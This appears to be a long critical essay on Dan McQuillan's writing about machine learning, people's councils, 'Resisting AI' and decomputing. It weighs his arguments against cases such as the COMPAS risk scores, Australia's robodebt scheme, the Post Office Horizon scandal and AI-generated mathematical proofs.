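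McQuillan's practical model was Graph Commons, a Turkish project that helped activists map the political and commercial connections behind the destruction of Gezi Park in Istanbul. It used network analysis rather than machine learning, but he hoped communities could take over machine learning in the same way, by setting the questions and deciding what the answers meant.

His own training would have been most relevant to this paper, yet he took his physics from Kuhn and Barad and did not mention his doctorate. He also left out how particle physicists use machine learning to pick rare events out of collision data, with a strong theory to check the results against.

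### People's councils

In his other 2018 paper, which Goldsmiths lists as *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning*, McQuillan first explained why he did not expect ethics rules or better programming to be enough, then proposed who should take over these systems.

Research ethics depends heavily on consent and independent review. The United States strengthened both after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived black men with syphilis for 40 years and left them untreated. McQuillan argued that machine learning bypasses these safeguards. Researchers often treat their data as already public, or as too remote from any person to need a review. People also can't give meaningful consent when nobody knows how their data will later be used.

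McQuillan's case against technical fixes rests on a dispute over software that scored American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, the company that made it, said that a score of 7 meant the same for everyone, since 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of black defendants with that score reoffended. But the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 42 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 22 per cent of white defendants.

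Both sets of figures can be right. In each of two hypothetical groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those the software rates high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it rates low risk. If 40 people reoffend in the first group and 28 in the second, the software must have rated 50 people high risk in the first and 20 in the second. It therefore wrongly rated as high risk 20 of the 60 people in the first group who did not reoffend (33 per cent) and 8 of the 72 in the second (11 per cent).

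If the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a programmer cannot make the scores fair in both senses. Someone has to decide which sense matters more, and McQuillan thought the people affected should take part in that decision.

A people's council would be an assembly of people seriously affected by a machine learning system. They would meet face to face, each with an equal say, to question the system's decisions and, if necessary, refuse them. Councils dealing with the same subject, such as borders or social care, could form regional councils and send deputies whom they could recall.

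One of McQuillan's precedents was the patients' council, through which users of mental health services made psychiatric professionals listen to their accounts of their experience. The council closely parallels his own volunteering as an advocate, but none of the three papers mentions that work, his career in physics or his work in Kosovo.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme, one of the paper's examples, shows how a case might go through a council, although the paper does not follow one through. The scheme compared welfare claimants' reported earnings with their tax records and demanded money back where the two seemed to differ. It often made this comparison by spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned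 A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and she would receive a demand for money she did not owe.

Members of a claimants' council could compare their demands for payment with their payslips. Casual and seasonal workers would soon notice that they shared a problem that each might otherwise have taken for a personal mistake. The council could then ask for the formula, call for a halt until officials had checked what people earned in each fortnight, and organise a joint refusal to pay.

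Robodebt was simple arithmetic, though, and a real risk score would be harder to challenge, because nobody can use a payslip to refute a score built from hundreds of weighted features. The council would have to ask how many of the people flagged really owed money, and whether the score wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. It would need a statistician's help to answer these questions, but that is manageable. Juries also rely on expert witnesses, and council members would not need a degree in statistics to choose between two kinds of error.

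The lack of power is a bigger problem. Australian claimants had found the fault in robodebt and campaigned publicly against the scheme since early 2017, but they could not make the government stop. The government carried on even after a Senate committee recommended that year that it put the scheme on hold. It gave up averaging only in late 2019, when it conceded in a court case that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful.

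McQuillan's precedents have the same weakness. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan to make heat pumps and wind turbines instead of weapons, and management rejected it. Arendt admired the councils of the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which Soviet troops crushed.

McQuillan did not say what legal powers a council would have or who would make an agency hand over its data. One possible reason, suggested by his 2015 paper, is that a council with statutory powers would depend on the legal order he distrusted. But a claimant cannot opt out of a score that an agency calculates without her. To stop the scoring, a council would need either legal powers or enough members to make the system unworkable.

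That November, Patel (2018) proposed a more conventional approach in an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She wanted wider public engagement to keep "society in the loop" as organisations developed algorithms, and raised the idea of an implicit social contract between the designers and the people affected. Governments and companies could adopt this approach more easily than McQuillan's councils, which were also meant for cases where the people affected did not want the system at all.

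## Resisting AI and the public role since 2022

McQuillan wrote several short pieces on the theme of *Resisting AI* before the book itself. Goldsmiths lists a 2019 chapter, "Non-fascist AI", and openDemocracy published his article "Towards an anti-fascist AI". In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), he still wanted to reclaim machine learning and reorganize it around people's councils and workers' councils. In *Resisting AI*, which Bristol University Press published in 2022, he gave priority to resistance.

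That summer he explained the word "anti-fascist" on his publisher's podcast, in ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*. By AI he meant a kind of computing together with the institutions that use it and the assumptions behind it. He feared what this combination would do in a crisis, when governments want a quick fix that doesn't change who holds power. He said most of his thinking came from reading other thinkers. He did not mention physics, Amnesty or Kosovo, and his 2023 interview with Computer Weekly does not cover how his earlier work led him to AI either.

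### The argument of the book

McQuillan set out his main argument in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an essay adapted from the book. He starts with how machine learning sorts people. A program fits a line, called a decision boundary, to past cases and puts each new person on one side of it. The data used to place a person need only correlate with the outcome.

One of his examples is NarxCare, a database that American doctors and pharmacists consult before they prescribe opioids. It scores each patient's risk of overdose. But vets write prescriptions for dogs in the owner's name, so the system can count a dog's medicine as its owner's. McQuillan reported that hospitals and doctors had refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis.

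He then argues that institutions want such scores because governments cut public services after the 2008 financial crash while demand for them rose, and scores offered a way to decide who would go without. McQuillan calls this rationing. For example, a council that can support only 100 of the 1,000 families who need help might use a program to rank them. If the council then halves the budget, 50 families drop below the line, although nothing about them has changed. The ranking looks technical, and it draws attention away from the decision to cut the budget.

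In his account, people below the line then struggle to get back above it. They may not know they have a score, and nobody can tell them exactly why they got it. Airbnb's patent for its "trait analyzer" describes scoring customers for traits such as "badness" and neuroticism, and taking their associates into account. McQuillan reported that Airbnb had banned users with excellent reviews, apparently because of whom they knew, though the company would not confirm this. He expects many such exclusions to add up to the "algorithmic states of exception" he described in his 2015 paper.

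McQuillan told ResearchPod that those in power turn to fascism when they can no longer keep control by the usual democratic methods, and that fascism has always been against workers. He argued that AI already helps employers act against workers. Amazon put cameras with image-recognition software in its American delivery vans. Drivers complained that when another car cut in front of them, the system recorded them as driving dangerously, which could cost them a bonus. He also pointed out that shops could infer a pregnancy from a woman's purchases long before the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. After that ruling, prosecutors might also want to use such inferences.

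McQuillan takes his argument as far as "necropolitics", the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for the power to decide who may live and who will be left to die. He thinks AI could make such decisions routine by treating some people as less worth supporting. He therefore wants people to refuse AI as it now exists and build alternatives from below, through councils and mutual aid. His model is again the Lucas Aerospace workers, who asked what else they could make with their skills.

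### From sorting people to fascism

McQuillan has made his political claim more cautiously than his book's subtitle suggests. "I'm not saying AI is fascist," he told Computer Weekly, but he said it "lends itself to those kinds of solutions".

Sorting people is not enough to support even this. Every state sorts people, by age for pensions and by income for tax, and a welfare state depends on it. An agency could use machine learning to find people who have never claimed a benefit they are entitled to, and send them money. The program would still sort people, but those it picked out would gain.

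McQuillan would answer by looking at who buys these systems and when. Agencies short of money have used them to hunt for fraud, and the Australian and Dutch welfare scandals support him. But this makes austerity a large part of the cause. His Covid example also points to politics more than to technology. In the first wave of the pandemic, British guidelines classed patients with learning disabilities or autism as "frail", which lowered their priority for ventilators. People wrote those guidelines without machine learning. McQuillan noted that none of the hundreds of AI tools developed for Covid had made any real difference.

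He also argues from history, pointing out that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation and regression, were eugenicists. McQuillan returned to this in 2026, when he appeared in Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* and joined the director on a panel after the premiere. According to Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*, he said that the link to eugenics "is not metaphorical". The history is accurate, but it doesn't show what the methods do now. Epidemiologists used correlation to link smoking with lung cancer, for example, and Galton's eugenics doesn't make that finding less valid.

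A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands found Jews by using a thorough population register that Dutch officials had compiled for other purposes before the occupation. Machine learning could make this kind of misuse worse, because it can cheaply infer things about millions of people that they never told the state. This danger is a good reason to limit what governments and companies may collect and infer, but a weaker reason to refuse every use of AI, including the carefully designed clinical tools that McQuillan had defended in 2018.

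Nathan Schneider, of the University of Colorado Boulder, reached a similar view in his review for *Information & Culture*. He praised the book as clear and generous to its readers, and thought McQuillan was right to draw attention to policing, borders and credit scores. But he concluded that the real enemy in those areas was the older power structures that now use the technology.

Schneider was harder on the remedy. He called the recent record of popular assemblies "tragically meager" and noted that a conventional trade union, the Writers Guild of America, had come closest to a major victory over corporate AI, through its strike. He also found little in the book about what a better technology would do, and nothing about the people who enjoy chatbots and use them inventively. These criticisms are fair, and the point about unions is useful to McQuillan's side, because his councils would need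 to find the members, money and power to stop work that a union already has. A more favourable notice, *How can AI become a "machinery of the commons"?*, consists largely of McQuillan's own text, so it is weak evidence of how readers judged the book.

### The House of Lords and the Post Office

ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. In September 2023, McQuillan sent *Written evidence submitted by The Department of Computing, Goldsmiths, University of London* to the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee, which had asked how large language models would develop over the next three years. He replied that they would never be "trustworthy, unbiased or truly productive", because their makers optimise them for plausible text and the models cannot check facts. He thought it "quite possible" that the bubble would burst within those three years.

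He told the committee that the greatest risk was that governments and businesses would use the excitement about AI to reorganise schools, hospitals and welfare without democratic debate. He borrowed Naomi Klein's term "shock doctrine" for this. He said the replacements would fail, but by then the old services might be gone, and a few companies would be charging rent for the new ones.

He also proposed a milder form of people's councils to the committee. Technology workers, professionals and local communities would form "councils on AI" and pass what they learned to regulators, who would set national rules. This partly fills a gap in his 2018 proposal, which gave councils no route to legal power. The newer proposal is hard to reconcile with his dismissal, in Computer Weekly the same year, of the hope that good government could sort out AI. Computer Weekly's later coverage of the inquiry highlighted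 the warning in his evidence about leaving consequential decisions to language models.

In 2024, McQuillan compared AI with the Post Office scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, over shortfalls caused by faults in Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system. In a Computer Weekly article, which Goldsmiths' *AI will create many more Post Office scandals, says academic* quotes at length, he predicted that AI's harms would make Horizon's "look like small beer". He argued that engineers could in principle have fixed Horizon's bugs, but that an AI system makes things up because of how it works.

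The Horizon case shows how much damage an institution can do by trusting a computer over the people who use it, though Horizon was ordinary software, so the case does not show that AI is worse. English law made this damage easier by presuming that computer evidence was reliable. McQuillan wanted to reverse the presumption, so that whoever relied on a computer's output would have to show it was sound. The proposal is practical and would have helped the sub-postmasters.

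McQuillan concluded that only "ordinary people coming together" stop the machine. The sub-postmasters did organise themselves, but they also needed the High Court, which found in 2019 that Horizon had not been reliable.

### General intelligence and extinction

McQuillan rejects the idea that AI threatens human survival. In the Lords evidence, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with cognitive abilities comparable to a human being's, able to solve complex problems in unfamiliar circumstances. He said that language models would "for sure" not produce it in the next three years. He called talk of existential risk "itself a form of hype", because it sustains the belief that the systems are powerful, and referred to the "fake dangers of rogue AGI". In *Public policymaking*, an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, he complained that such fears had drawn attention away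 from everyday injustices in welfare, health and education. In his 2022 essay, he tied the concept of AGI to historical attempts to justify racial superiority.

A warning about AI can be true even if it is also good publicity, so calling it hype does not refute it. It has also become harder to explain such warnings as advertising. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that several leading AI executives backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, while others objected to the idea. Companies do not usually advertise a product by asking for limits on it, although a slowdown might also protect the leading firms from rivals. McQuillan's case therefore rests mostly on his view of what the technology can do.

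### Decomputing

McQuillan's recent work has concentrated on what should replace AI. By June 2025, when Utrata interviewed him for *Abolish AI!!*, he was Senior Lecturer in Critical AI. He is a Co-Investigator in the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, according to his Lords evidence. The Economic and Social Research Council funds the centre and is listed among the funders of his 2026 papers.

He calls the new programme decomputing. An early form of the idea appears in the 2022 essay, where he wrote, "We already have all the computing we need." He was using the word "decomputing" by June 2024, when HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quoted him calling it "a logic for resisting datacentres". In the Rowntree article, he defined it as depending less on large-scale computing, involving affected communities as much as possible, and recognising that calculation cannot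 replace judgement.

He developed the idea in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, a 2025 article about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led under President Trump. DOGE's staff used a language model to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. They instructed it to label contracts for diversity programmes "munchable", meaning ready to cancel, and to spare those that directly supported patient care. The department had 76,000 contracts and 30 days to review them. McQuillan argued that a handful of people could do this because the state had already centralised its systems, so that anyone with the right passwords could control them and the experience of careful civil servants mattered little.

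People's councils remain central to the programme, but in 2018 McQuillan mainly imagined a council questioning a system that an agency had already chosen. Under decomputing, councils can step in much earlier by opposing the data centre. A data centre needs land, water and a grid connection, so local people may be able to stop it before anyone uses the software. As an example of what is at stake, McQuillan reported that new housing in West London stalled because data centres were taking up the grid's capacity.

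It also gives councils a way to judge a tool. McQuillan took the idea of "conviviality" from the social critic Ivan Illich, who wanted tools that increase people's freedom without making them dependent. The researcher Andrea Vetter turned this into questions, such as how a technology affects relations between people. A council of home carers might accept a shared calendar that lets them swap visits, and reject a system that times each visit and docks their pay, even if it saved more money.

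The wider aim is degrowth, a planned move away from economies that depend on constant expansion. McQuillan's example of the alternative is the former GKN factory in Italy, where workers occupied the plant and set out to make cargo bikes and solar panels instead of lorry axles. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), he also rejected "digital sovereignty", the policy of building a country's own AI to end its dependence on foreign companies. He argued that it would leave the drive for scale in place and help the far right.

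*Beyond AI*, a preprint from September 2026, applies the programme to the infrastructure of everyday life. As in the earlier paper, McQuillan called for "deautomatisation" and put care at the centre. He also argued that people could reclaim critical infrastructure even while the wider political order was collapsing. He drew partly on British cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. He had already praised Stafford Beer, one of its leading figures, to Computer Weekly. In Beer's approach, local groups deal with local problems, and larger bodies coordinate what they share, such as natural resources. This at least suggests a way that many small councils might run something as large as an electricity grid.

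Focusing on scale misses some of the worst cases in McQuillan's own work, which needed very little computing. Blocking every new data centre in Australia would not have prevented robodebt. Asking claimants the questions about conviviality would have exposed the harm, since they could have said at once what robodebt did to them, but only if the government had to listen. A company that loses a planning dispute can also build in another town, so councils would need to cooperate across regions, or have a national law behind them, to do more than move the problem.

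### The claim that AI cannot deliver

In a March 2026 talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, McQuillan described AI as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". *Beyond AI* makes the same point. In autumn 2026, he and five colleagues in Goldsmiths' Critical AI Network convened a year-long seminar, "Yet Another Machine for Producing Gods". The opening topic in the Centre for Philosophy and Critical Thought's *CPCT Research Seminar 2026-27* was "AI Does Not Work". McQuillan led the session on scale on 11 November.

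On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large grid, and since the late 1970s researchers had tried to prove that no similarly short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

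A technology that does this is not functionally incapable, and McQuillan was wrong to say that language models would never be "truly productive". The reason he gave the Lords was that a model aims at plausibility and cannot check facts. But according to Aaronson, both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A model can produce many plausible but false arguments, and Lean will reject them until one is right.

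No such checker exists to determine whether a claimant is lying about her income. His warning about unreliable output therefore still largely applies in a benefits office, where a mistake may go unnoticed until it has ruined someone. He could also reply that by "claims" he meant promises to rescue public services and the economy, which proving a theorem does not fulfil. That is reasonable, but he then needs evidence about each use of AI, which a general verdict on the technology does not provide.

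Several of his arguments do depend on the general verdict that AI does not work. He told the Lords there was "little doubt" that attempts to replace workers with language models would fail, and he expected a bubble to burst for the same reason. By his own account, massive investment was continuing in March 2026. He starts the talk with the puzzle of why governments and companies keep paying for something that does not work, and much of that puzzle disappears if it often does. His dismissal of extinction risk is also open to challenge. The proofs came almost three months after his three-year forecast ended, and they do not show that AI has every human ability, but they do meet the part of his definition about solving complex problems in unfamiliar circumstances.

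McQuillan's objections to rationing, secret scores and the power of a few companies do not depend on AI failing, and neither does his argument that people should have a say in systems that govern their lives. He made these arguments in 2022 while telling ResearchPod that AI was "very impressive" and that language was its big area of breakthrough. Some of these arguments become stronger as the technology improves, because an employer has more reason to replace staff with a system that does the job well, and a government has more use for a program that is usually right about who is pregnant or who will join a protest.
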